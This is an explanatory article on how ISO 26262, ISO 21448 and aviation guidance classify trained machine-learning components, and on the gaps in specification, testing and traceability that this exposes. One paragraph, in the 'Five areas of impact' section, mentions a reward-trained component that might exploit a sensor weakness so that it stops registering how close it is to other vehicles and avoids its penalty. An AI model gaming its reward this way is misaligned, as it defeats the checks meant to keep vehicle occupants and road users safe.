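# How functional safety standards classify machine learning components

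## What functional safety standards require, and three ways to classify a trained model

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and software functions behaving correctly. A worn brake pad is a mechanical problem, whereas a brake controller that releases pressure at the wrong moment is a functional safety problem. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and industrial equipment follow standards for finding such dangers, deciding how much care each deserves, and showing that they took enough.

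Functional safety standards were designed for two kinds of component: hardware, which wears out and breaks, and software, which people specify and then code. Machine learning fits neither description well. A pedestrian detector runs on a processor like any other program, but instead of a programmer writing its rules for distinguishing pedestrians from lamp posts, an algorithm derived them from example images. The result is a trained model, and the part of the product that contains it is an ML component. A standards committee has to decide how to classify ML components because the classification determines which requirements apply to them.

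### From a hazard to a test

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) shows how the established method works. It applies the early stages of ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, to an ordinary car's brakes, with antilock and stability control. The US road safety agency NHTSA sponsored the work, which followed the standard's first edition, published in 2011.

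One of their hazards is "insufficient vehicle deceleration", meaning that the car slows less than it should. The analysts rate each hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the likelihood of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", a level below A that requires only ordinary quality management. S3, E4 and C3 together give D, and each step down on any one scale lowers the result by one level.

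Losing control of the car's forward motion while braking hard at medium speed in heavy traffic gets the highest rating on all three scales, so it is classified as ASIL D. Unwanted rotation during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed could cause equally bad injuries, but it is classified as ASIL B because that situation is rarer (E2). These ratings are judgements. One analyst rated an unintended propulsion scenario C2, another rated it C3, and they never agreed.

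Each hazard is then assigned a safety goal, which inherits the hazard's ASIL. Here the goal is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions, at ASIL D. Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements from eight such goals, including 91 for the brake control module. One requires that, if a component and its backup both fail, the system fall back on the purely mechanical brakes within a set time and show the driver a red warning light. The time is given as "TBD seconds", which a manufacturer would have to fill in.

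Design comes next, and it is the first stage at which a higher integrity level adds expense. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces one of the standard's tables of software design methods. At ASIL C, the only error-handling method the standard highly recommends is graceful degradation, which means giving up functions in an orderly way. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, a second channel that does the same job separately. Programmers write the code to this design. Testers then check each unit against its own design, the assembled software against the architecture, and finally the vehicle against the safety goal.

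Engineers draw the sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from goals through requirements and architecture to individual units of code. The right arm runs back up through the tests, with each test drawn level with the specification it checks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of the standard's second edition, uses this V-model as the reference process for product development.

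Traceability connects the stages of the V. A reviewer can trace a line of code in the brake controller up to a requirement, then to the safety goal and the hazard it addresses, or trace from the hazard back down to the code. Reviewers can use these links to find code that no requirement calls for and requirements that have no test to show they are met.

### Random and systematic failures

The antilock function might keep releasing pressure at one wheel after the wheel has stopped slipping, so that the car brakes too little. The possible causes Becker and colleagues list include an internal short circuit in the wheel speed sensor and a control algorithm that keeps repeating its last command when no new speed reading arrives.

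The short circuit is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a given sensor will break, but across many sensors there is a failure rate, and an engineer can set a target for that rate or fit a second sensor. The flaw in the algorithm is a systematic failure. It is present in every car that leaves the factory and causes a malfunction whenever the reading is late. A second computer running the same program would make the same mistake. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) names these two types of failure as the root causes of the malfunctions that the standard covers.

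Design mistakes have no useful failure rate, so the standards address systematic failures by regulating the development process. Higher integrity levels require more rigorous design, review and testing, and more documentation. Aviation calls this development assurance and grades it by Development Assurance Level (DAL), from A, the strictest, to E. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines it as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. This definition assumes that requirements exist and are detailed enough to contain errors.

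### How a trained model comes about

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team published everything, including the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They developed the ML component, which recognises pedestrians in camera images, roughly as follows.

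Engineers first write down what the images must cover, then collect or generate them and label the pedestrians. They divide the images into development data for training, internal test data for checking progress, and verification data that must not influence the training.

The next step is to train the model, a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The model is a function f(x; θ), where x is an image and θ stands for all the parameters. A training algorithm feeds in labelled images, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts θ slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the average error on the training examples is small.

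After that the developers freeze θ, check the model on the verification data and install it in the system. On the road the model only performs inference and does not learn. It applies the same fixed arithmetic to each new image and outputs boxes around the objects it detects, with a probability for each class of object.

A reviewer can trace the requirements and check the training data, but cannot trace individual parameter values to a requirement. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good requirement that traces to a hazard, and that engineers can specify the data in detail and check the collected images against that specification. A reviewer can also inspect the code that runs the network's layers like any other code, but the same code could run a network that detects cats. The behaviour that matters for safety depends on the parameters θ, whose values are set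 by the training algorithm. Training again on the same images may produce different values.

Salay and colleagues think the training images cannot count as the specification, because the set is necessarily incomplete and the car will encounter pedestrians who are not in it. Training doesn't verify the model either, since it fits the model to those same images. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, they add that a complete specification may be impossible in principle for a task such as recognising a pedestrian. Partial specifications are possible. For example, requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall rules out some false alarms.

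Trained models also don't fit neatly into the division between random and systematic failures. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image every time, so its errors recur under the same conditions, as systematic failures do. But there may be no identifiable mistake to correct. Developers release the model knowing that it will sometimes be wrong, and they describe how often with an error rate, as engineers do for random hardware failures. This rate is less reliable than a sensor's failure rate because it comes from a finite test set, and conditions on the road may differ from those in the test.

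### Three classifications

Committees have had three broad answers open to them.

The software classification treats an ML component as software, so the existing software requirements apply. Salay and colleagues start from this position, calling an ML component "a specialized type of software component". ECSS (2023), a draft handbook from the European space standards body, likewise describes machine learning as a change in how software is created. A company must then meet the software requirements for the component's integrity level and justify whatever does not fit. It helps that companies and assessors already know those requirements, but many of the requirements rely on a person being able to read the code.

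Under the separate-technology classification, an ML component has its own lifecycle and its own evidence. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a certification framework based on requirements is unsuitable for a component built from data. Developers must then provide evidence about the data, the training and the model's measured performance. For the pedestrian detector, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York framework for assuring ML components. It required 34 separate pieces of evidence for one model in a deliberately narrow set of operating conditions.

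The system-level classification treats the safety of an ML component as a property of the whole system in its setting. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one video frame may do no harm if it finds the same pedestrian in the next. A detector with an excellent average score may still be dangerous if its misses cluster at dusk. Borg and colleagues cite research that found many safety violations do not show up in tests of the model alone. The developer must argue, with evidence from the complete system, that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. This evidence comes from the level at which harm would occur, but the approach is less help to a supplier who makes only the detector and wants to know how good it has to be.

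The three ways of classifying a model can be combined. Much of AMLAS concerns data and training, but it begins with the safety requirements of the whole system and ends with tests of the model installed in that system.

### A word with two meanings

The term "item" can mislead anyone who compares car and aircraft standards. In ISO 26262, an item is the system, or group of systems, that carries out a vehicle function. Ward gives braking and steering as examples, and Schrade's thesis on electromechanical brakes treats the entire brake system as one item.

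In aviation, the item is the lowest level of the design hierarchy, below the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *AMC 20-193* (2022) defines it as a hardware or software element with "bounded and well-defined interfaces". *Hardware and Software Development and Integration per SAE ARP4754A*, which explains the industry's guidelines for aircraft development, describes a system as two or more items brought together. Each item receives its own level of rigour, called the item development assurance level (IDAL). This hierarchy is the reverse of the one used for cars, where an item contains systems. An ML component in a car is a small part of an item, but classifying one in an aircraft involves deciding whether it is one item, several items, or something the term does not fit.

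### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees draft its standards. When the first edition of ISO 26262 was published, an International Standard needed approval from at least 75% of the member bodies voting, according to the marked-up version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). International Standards such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and IEC 61508 are the most settled kind of document. IEC 61508 is the parent of ISO 26262 and comes from the IEC, ISO's electrotechnical counterpart.

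Two lesser kinds of ISO document matter for machine learning, where agreement has been slow. A publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800, meets an urgent market need. According to ISO, it lasts at most six years, after which ISO may turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it. A technical report, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469, provides information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot meaningfully claim to comply with it. The American organisation UL publishes its own standards, including UL 4600.

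None of these standards is law by itself. Carmakers follow ISO 26262 because the industry expects it, and they can require it in contracts with suppliers. Ward describes the standard as a framework that specifies "what" developers must do but not necessarily "how".

Aviation works differently, because nobody may sell a new type of airliner without a regulator's approval. The binding rules are short and general, so regulators such as EASA and the FAA publish guidance describing a means of compliance, a method they will accept as showing that a product meets the rule. The FAA states that its guidance on system design lacks the force of law and describes an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), on aircraft software, also lets applicants use another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. In practice, having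 to meet these conditions gives applicants a strong incentive to use the published method.

Industry bodies such as EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA and SAE in the United States often write the detailed method. One example is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint EUROCAE and SAE project on machine learning. Such documents are advice among engineers until a regulator recognizes them as an accepted route to approval.

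## ISO 26262: the trained model as software

The first edition of ISO 26262, published in November 2011, had a part for hardware and a part for software but no special provision for machine learning, so trained models were classified as software by default. A trained pedestrian detector, for example, is a program that runs on a computer in the car, so a carmaker that wanted to use one had to apply Part 6, "Product development at the software level".

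Part 6 assumes that developers know what software should do before they build it and that a colleague can read the result. Between 2012 and 2018, several groups of engineers and researchers worked out how badly trained models fit these assumptions and what companies could do about it.

### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car parts supplier Bosch published one of these analyses in 2012. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, looks closely at the step from a safety goal to a requirement that a programmer can implement.

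A requirement that an emergency brake must never activate unintentionally can't be built or tested until somebody decides what "unintentionally" means. One possible definition is that the brake must not activate when the system detects no obstacle. This assumes that braking is unintended only when nothing is in the way. Spanfelner and colleagues call a set of such assumptions a deductive model. Here "model" means the engineers' own picture of the world, not a trained model.

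Physical models of antilock brakes and stability control are complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification from them. Airbags rely on a cruder physical model, which treats a crash as a certain acceleration in a certain direction. In a case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2009, a pothole had produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and caused an accident, even though the software had met its specification. Still, the engineers had a rule before they built anything, so they could study in advance how often a harmless event resembles a crash.

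Recognising objects is harder because nobody can write down the rule. Engineers instead start with samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving video. They pick a general mathematical form, such as a neural network, and fit it to the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger of picking the wrong form with a few points from a sine wave. A straight line fits the points well enough, but no choice of slope and height will make it match the whole wave.

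A trained model violates the premise of the V-model. Each level on the left arm should refine the level above it, so that a team that correctly implements the lowest requirements also fulfils the safety goal. But for a trained model, the software team receives only generic requirements to build a certain type of network and learning algorithm. Everything specific to the safety goal enters later through the parameters, and only the sample data specifies what those should be.

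The tests on the right arm of the V-model are also less useful. Testers can confirm that every neuron computes what it should, as the standard's code coverage criteria would require, but this does little to show that the brake meets its safety goal, because an untrained neuron has no connection with braking. Tests on the sample data show only that the system handles those samples.

The gap also makes it harder to say what counts as a systematic failure, because software that handles every sample correctly has met its own specification even if the car then brakes for a shadow. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that the engineers still made a systematic error, by choosing an unsuitable type of model or inadequate samples, but that the error is visible only at the level of the safety goal.

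Salay and colleagues applied the argument to pedestrians, citing psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. If so, some driving functions may need machine learning, and a standard that required complete specifications would rule out those functions.

The argument concerns the task more than the technique. The longest worked example in the 2012 analysis is an emergency brake whose radar sensor might mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car, and nothing in the example requires a trained model. A team that wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would face the same gap. Trained models are central to the problem because companies use them for these tasks.

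Spanfelner and colleagues proposed handling the gap roughly as ISO 26262 handles random hardware failures, by measuring a rate and deciding whether it is low enough. For a camera system, engineers would list the conditions that impair recognition and build a test set from combinations of them, leaving out sufficiently rare combinations. They would measure the false alarm rate, account for the other circumstances needed for an accident, and compare the result with a limit agreed in advance. They would keep monitoring after the car went on sale. Developers would have to accept some failed tests under this scheme, and someone would have to set the acceptable number.

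They wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to address the subject. They argued that a committee that excluded such shortcomings would, to be consistent, have to exclude airbags and stability control too, since those also depend on simplified models of the world, and that little would then remain for the standard to cover.

### Five areas of impact

Salay and colleagues searched all ten parts of the 2011 edition for places where an ML component would need different treatment from other software. They found five, one in the hazard analysis of Part 3 and four in Part 6.

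The problem in Part 3 is that its definition of a hazard requires a malfunction. A driver who trusts an automated steering function too much may stop watching the road and gradually lose the skill to take over. This can cause a crash even when every component works as designed and nobody has misused anything. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues consider that category too simple for such behaviour and recommend a broader definition of hazard.

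The paper treats some stranger possibilities as less worrying. A component trained by rewards might learn to exploit a weakness in the car's sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is to other vehicles, which would let it avoid the penalty for driving too close. The cause would be a badly designed reward, which is a fault, and the existing rules can handle faults.

A trained model can have kinds of fault that ordinary software lacks, such as a poor network layout, a flawed learning algorithm or bad training data. But all of them lead to the same kind of failure, a wrong output for some input, which is also how most software fails. The failure analysis in ISO 26262 therefore still works, but developers need better tools for finding the faults. One such tool traces misclassifications back to errors in the training data.

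A model trained on examples lacks a complete specification. Salay and colleagues recommend conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function. Elsewhere, they recommend relaxing the requirement for a complete specification and adding rules on the quality and coverage of the training data. They doubt that more data alone will make errors rare enough at a high ASIL, so the system around the model would have to tolerate mistakes, for instance by running two pedestrian recognisers trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning.

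The fourth area is how extensively a company uses machine learning, from a single component to one network that drives the car. The fifth is the many techniques that Part 6 prescribes.

### Sorting the techniques

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software development techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units of code and 41 to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture and that trained models would appear only inside units, so their reported result covers only the 34 unit-level techniques.

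The paper puts each technique into one of three categories. Some techniques apply without change, mostly because they treat the component as a black box. Boundary value analysis, in which testers try inputs at the edges of the permitted range, works the same way regardless of who or what produced the component. Fault injection also applies without change, although it involves looking inside the component. Testers can break links in a network or randomly alter its weights and observe the effect.

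Other techniques, such as the walk-through, need adapting. In a walk-through, a programmer leads colleagues through the code while they look for mistakes. Nobody can do this with millions of numerical weights, but a team might do something similar with a method that explains the network's behaviour.

The remaining techniques, roughly 14 of the 34 (about 40%), make sense only for code. One forbids using the same variable name for more than one purpose, but a trained model has no variable names that anyone chose.

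The standard highly recommends many of the techniques that do carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower. Salay and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. The likely reason is the coding rules, such as those on pointers and global variables, which have no meaning for a trained model. Part 6 grades several of these rules more leniently at ASIL A and highly recommends them at ASIL D, so the highly recommended group includes more of them as the level rises.

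The 40% figure is a count, so it gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a review of the whole design. A company loses little when a naming rule drops out, but it loses more when the walk-through does, because Part 6 relies on such reviews to catch mistakes that tests miss. Salay and colleagues also note that Part 6 leans towards languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of commands, and that this makes it awkward for mature alternatives such as functional programming too. Part of the 40% therefore reflects that leaning rather than anything specific to machine learning.

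### The 2018 follow-up

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) is a much longer follow-up by two of the earlier study's three authors. It still uses the 2011 edition, and it goes through Part 6 requirement by requirement and drafts amended wording. It counts 83 methods instead of 75, apparently because it includes eight topics for coding guidelines.

They trace the difficulties to two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the fact that people cannot interpret the model, and they calculate how much each one costs. For a given ASIL *a*, the score is

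S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all the methods *m* of one kind, verification or testing. C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it does not. R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is lost.

A model that is interpretable but has no specification scores 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. An opaque model with a specification scores 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. This makes sense because a reviewer has to understand how the model works, while a tester mainly needs to know the correct output.

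Salay and Czarnecki give no score for a model that has no specification and is also unreadable, as is usually the case for a neural network that detects pedestrians. But methods that need either a specification or a readable model cannot work on such a network, so it can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores hardly vary between ASILs. Since the calculation leaves out the coding rules, this supports the suspicion that those rules cause the clustering at lower levels.

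The follow-up paper replaces general recommendations with specific duties. Developers would have to show that they need machine learning before using it, and if a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement, they would have to write one instead. This rule would allow machine learning for "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", which nobody can fully specify, but not for "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which ordinary signal processing on lidar and radar data can handle. Detecting every obstacle is enough for a car that only needs to avoid hitting people, but not for one that has to choose what to hit when a collision is unavoidable. The rule puts ease of assurance ahead of performance, since a company could not use a trained model for a specifiable task merely because the model did it better.

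Developers who pass the gate would have to produce two documents in place of a complete specification. One is the strongest partial specification they can write. It might include a sufficient condition (anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected and standing up, is a pedestrian) and a necessary one (a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall). The sufficient condition cannot serve as a definition, because a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian but does not meet it. The specification might also include invariants, which are changes to the input that must not affect the output. If *g* shifts an image one pixel to the right, the classifier F should satisfy F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. The specification could also require invariance to snow and low light.

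Partial specifications have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The condition about arms and legs can be written in formal logic, but a computer can check it against an image only if it can recognise an arm, and nobody can fully specify how to do that either.

The other document requires the data set to cover the range of possible inputs and to include more examples of the riskier ones, so that the model makes fewer mistakes where mistakes are most dangerous. Developers must then verify that the data meets these requirements. In effect, part of the specification describes the data used to train the component instead of the component's behaviour.

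For the methods that apply to software units, their assessment comes out as follows.

| Methods for a software unit | Number | With a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Usable, though few standard notations exist |
| Design and coding principles | 10 | Do not apply |
| Ways of verifying design and code | 8 | Mostly usable, but rely heavily on people being able to interpret the model |
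| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Mostly usable, some with adaptation |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Usable, given a partial specification |
| Measures of code coverage | 3 | Need substitutes |

The unit testing requirement causes more trouble than the table suggests. Unit tests must show that the software provides its specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failed test is serious at every ASIL. Programmers can always fix a bug once they know which input triggers it, but a pedestrian detector normally gets some of its test images wrong, and retraining it to fix those may introduce other mistakes. The standard would accept a very low failure rate if the detector were hardware.

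Classifying the model as software therefore subjects it to a rule that fits it poorly. Salay and Czarnecki argue that the tolerable error rate should depend on the safety requirement and its ASIL, and that other parts of the system should catch the remaining errors. They don't propose any figures. In one of their designs, a conservative rule takes over whenever the detector's output is uncertain and treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. Spanfelner and colleagues also wanted a tolerable error rate, but for the system as a whole.

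They also want developers to check why the model passed each test. A detector might pass for the wrong reason, such as by picking out pedestrians from the average brightness of the image, and then fail in another city.

### Requirements stated by intent

Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the purpose of each inapplicable technique and let developers choose how to achieve it. For example, the ban on reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. ISO 26262 could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, and developers of any kind of software could then look for one that suits their software.

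ISO 26262 already exempted model-based development, in which engineers typically design a function as a diagram and a tool generates the code, from some requirements. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods combined with an industry study, concludes that some process requirements plainly cannot apply to ML-based units either, and compares the two cases. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues at the safety consultancy exida also found, in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), that the standard does not cover the specific properties of machine learning. They tried to organise machine learning development within the standard's existing process.

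The follow-up study tests the idea by identifying the intent of each requirement and assessing whether a trained model can meet it. Code coverage, which is meant to reveal parts of a program that no test has exercised, adapts well to trained models. Decision trees have branches, so the existing measures apply directly. For neural networks, researchers have proposed neuron coverage and a version of MC/DC, a measure that checks whether each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own.

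The ten design and coding principles in ISO 26262 fit trained models poorly. They aim to prevent faults and keep a program understandable, and Salay and Czarnecki agree that both aims matter for trained models. But they found no generally accepted design principles that would achieve these aims, and they record this as a gap. A requirement to use accepted techniques is of little help to a developer when there are none. The decision would fall to the assessor reviewing each product, and two assessors might well disagree.

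Even code coverage carries over to neural networks less well than it appears to. An unexecuted line of code identifies specific behaviour that nobody has checked, but an assessor learns much less from knowing that a test image activated a neuron, since the network may still miss a person in a wheelchair. The objection Spanfelner and colleagues raised about testing untrained neurons partly applies here too, because a measure can follow a network's structure closely and still provide little evidence about the safety goal.

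Stating requirements by intent is still sensible, because Part 6 would then not exclude good engineering merely for failing to resemble C code, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The proposal implicitly recognizes this, since it would also have techniques judged on their maturity, and few techniques for neural networks would have counted as mature in 2018.

### End-to-end networks

Salay and colleagues object most firmly to end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into driving commands without separate programs for finding lanes or planning a path. They recommend that ISO 26262 permit machine learning only inside individual components.

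Part 6 of ISO 26262 treats software as a hierarchy of components, so that an assessor can understand a complicated system one piece at a time. An end-to-end network isn't divided into components this way. Researchers may find regions of a trained network that seem to do distinct jobs, but no engineer designed them, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. An end-to-end network may also need an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture.

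This is a convincing account of what Part 6 can handle. With a separate pedestrian detector, a reviewer can trace "identify pedestrians" to a hazard and count how often the detector fails. If one network turns camera images straight into steering commands, there may be no point at which anyone can check whether it registered the pedestrian. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that keeping machine learning inside components does not guarantee that such checks are possible, because an architecture could consist of a single enormous component.

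The advice has had less influence on the industry. Tesla moved its driver assistance on city streets to an end-to-end network in 2024, and research on such systems has continued. The designs have also changed since 2017. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes systems that penalise collisions during training, restrict the space the car may drive into, or add a separate emergency braking module. According to the survey, these systems can be safer than earlier networks that controlled the car directly, but the public evidence consists mainly of benchmark results, and formal verification lags far behind.

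According to the survey, a practical system will probably need something that constrains or monitors the learned planner while the car is driving. *UniSTPA* (2025), a safety analysis framework for end-to-end driving, also includes a safety monitor in the control loop. This resembles a design that Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, in which a programmed component guarantees safety and the trained model optimises the driving within the limits that component sets. The design is attractive to anyone who has to comply with ISO 26262 because the monitor is ordinary software with a specification, so Part 6 is easy to apply to it.

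However, the monitor also has to detect what is around the car. If it has to recognise pedestrians, it has to perform the same task that nobody can specify. It avoids this only where a simpler requirement is enough, such as keeping clear of every solid object. A car that strictly obeyed such a rule might not be able to get through a busy city street.

If ISO 26262 banned end-to-end networks, companies would still put them on the road, but would assess them under another document or under none. The recommendation is more persuasive as a warning that developers who choose such a design will lack much of the evidence Part 6 calls for and will need an independent safeguard that they can specify and test.

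### The second and third editions

The second edition, published in December 2018, extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles, but the published scope of Part 6 does not mention machine learning. According to ISO (2018), Part 6 covers configurable software and does not address the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has malfunctioned. So ISO 26262 did not meet the request that Spanfelner and colleagues had made for the second edition, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses functional insufficiencies instead.

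ISO reviewed Part 6 in 2024 and confirmed it without a new edition, so a trained model in a new car is still subject to software requirements published in 2018. The figures in the two Salay studies are based on the 2011 edition, and the exact counts may not apply to the 2018 edition.

Work on a third edition is well advanced. Ward, the head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, said in January 2024 that it was just starting and would probably lead to publication in the last quarter of 2027. The parts have since moved at different speeds:

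- Part 1, the vocabulary, was a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026, according to ISO (2026).
- Part 5, on hardware, has reached the stage of a draft international standard, and ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on it on 14 October 2026.
- Part 8, on supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools, went to a ballot of the same length on the same day, as ISO (2026) records.
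- Part 6, the one that matters most for trained models, began as a project in October 2024. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *ISO/WD 26262-6* (2024), lists it under a working draft number.

The ballots on Parts 5 and 8 run until early January 2027, so publication late that year is still plausible. Both drafts continue to exclude nominal performance.

UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a company blog post from early in the process, gives the most specific public account of the plans for machine learning. It lists three changes the committee would make: tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning, extend Annex C to cover the configuration of machine learning, and add guidelines on handling training data. The post gives no source for the list, and drafts can change a good deal in nearly three years.

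If the plans hold, the third edition will keep the software classification but adjust it through Annex C, which BSI, the British standards body, lists in the contents of a second-edition draft as a binding annex on software configuration. Carmakers often install one program in many vehicles and adapt it with stored values, for example to suit a particular engine. A trained model is similar because a general program runs the network and the parameters determine what the network does. Treating the parameters as configuration data would give them a place in Part 6, which they have so far lacked, and subject them to existing practices for checking and version control.

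The comparison is limited, because an engineer who sets an idle speed knows what the number means and which values would be dangerous. A single weight in a neural network has no meaning on its own, so no one can give a permitted range for it. Version control would show which parameters are in the car, but a developer would still have to show that the network recognises pedestrians with them. The guidelines on training data would presumably have to help with this, and they would bring Part 6 closer to the two-document approach that Salay and Czarnecki drafted in 2018.

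The committee also has to make its text compatible with ISO/PAS 8800, which has since made the AI element a separate category. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of battery software, already applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 to the whole vehicle function and its non-AI parts. In 2024, Ward listed aligning ISO 26262 with the new AI standards as an open question. A Part 6 with its own rules for machine learning would overlap with ISO/PAS 8800, and developers would need to know which rules take precedence for the same model.

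## ISO 21448 (SOTIF): wrong outputs that are not faults

A car can violate a safety goal even when no part of it has failed, for example when a working camera misses a pedestrian at dusk. ISO 26262 deals with failures, so it did not cover such cases. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a working group formed during the revision of that standard between 2016 and 2018 to handle them separately.

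The group's work became ISO 21448, first as a publicly available specification in January 2019 and then as a full standard in June 2022. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". The 2019 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, mainly covered emergency braking and driver assistance under human supervision. The 2022 edition covers every level of automation and adds a clause on monitoring for problems after the cars go on sale.

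Both editions exclude existing airbag and stability control systems because engineers already have trusted ways of testing them. This exclusion is practical, but it doesn't really resolve the objection from Spanfelner and colleagues that these systems also depend on simplified models.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) cites two regulations that give ISO 21448 legal weight. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety auditors to be competent in the standard, and a German ordinance on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

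The 2022 edition also formally places trained models under ISO 21448. Its table of causes of harm assigns faults in the electrical and electronic system to ISO 26262 and "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). The 2019 version of the table had no row for insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

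A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO divides these into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range.

An insufficiency can do harm only when something on the road activates it, which ISO calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The insufficiency is the algorithm's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

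A wrong output usually causes harm only under further conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, separate the conditions that affect what the car perceives from those that affect the consequences. For example, the colour of an obstacle may cause a camera to miss it, while a slippery road makes a crash more likely. Each of these affects only one stage, whereas the presence of the obstacle affects both. This separation lets an analyst study how dangerous it would be not to brake before knowing anything about the detector.

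### One missed pedestrian in four areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Early in a project, both the known and unknown hazardous areas may be too large. The developers' task is to shrink them until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The 2019 specification gives an example of a missed pedestrian. A detector correctly recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but the system then discards the detection because the person is moving faster than a pedestrian should.

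Suppose nobody on the team has thought of skateboarders. The scenario is then unknown and hazardous, and no test covers it. A test car later passes a skateboarder on the pavement, and an engineer reviewing the recording notices that the system ignored her. She was never in the car's path, so nobody was in danger, but the scenario is now known and hazardous.

The team could now raise the speed limit in the plausibility check, restrict the function to roads without skateboarders, or, as ISO suggests, add a collision mitigation system with independent sensing. If tests then show that the car brakes in time, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous. If the test car had never met a skateboarder, the scenario would have stayed in the unknown hazardous area until a customer met one, which is why the 2022 edition requires monitoring in the field.

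The remaining area contains the unknown scenarios that the car would handle safely, perhaps encountering a person on stilts. ISO 21448 mentions this area for completeness but does not use it.

A hand-written rule caused this miss. If the trained detector had failed to detect the skateboarder because the training images contained too few of them, the team would have followed the same steps and perhaps retrained the model. ISO 21448 is therefore closest to the system-level classification. It defines the intended functionality at the vehicle level, and the technique that produced the wrong output matters mainly when the team looks for causes and remedies.

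*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs unlike the training data as an example of the unknown hazardous area, and inputs outside the operational design domain as an example of the known hazardous area. These examples are useful for deciding where to look for hazards, but a detector can also miss a pedestrian who closely resembles those in its training images.

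### Is a misclassification a fault?

Salay and colleagues treated a trained model's wrong output as an ordinary software failure, which the failure analysis in ISO 26262 already covers. Under ISO 21448, the same output is a performance limitation. In the introduction to the 2022 edition, ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. ISO 26262 covers departures from the intended function, which is itself presumed safe.

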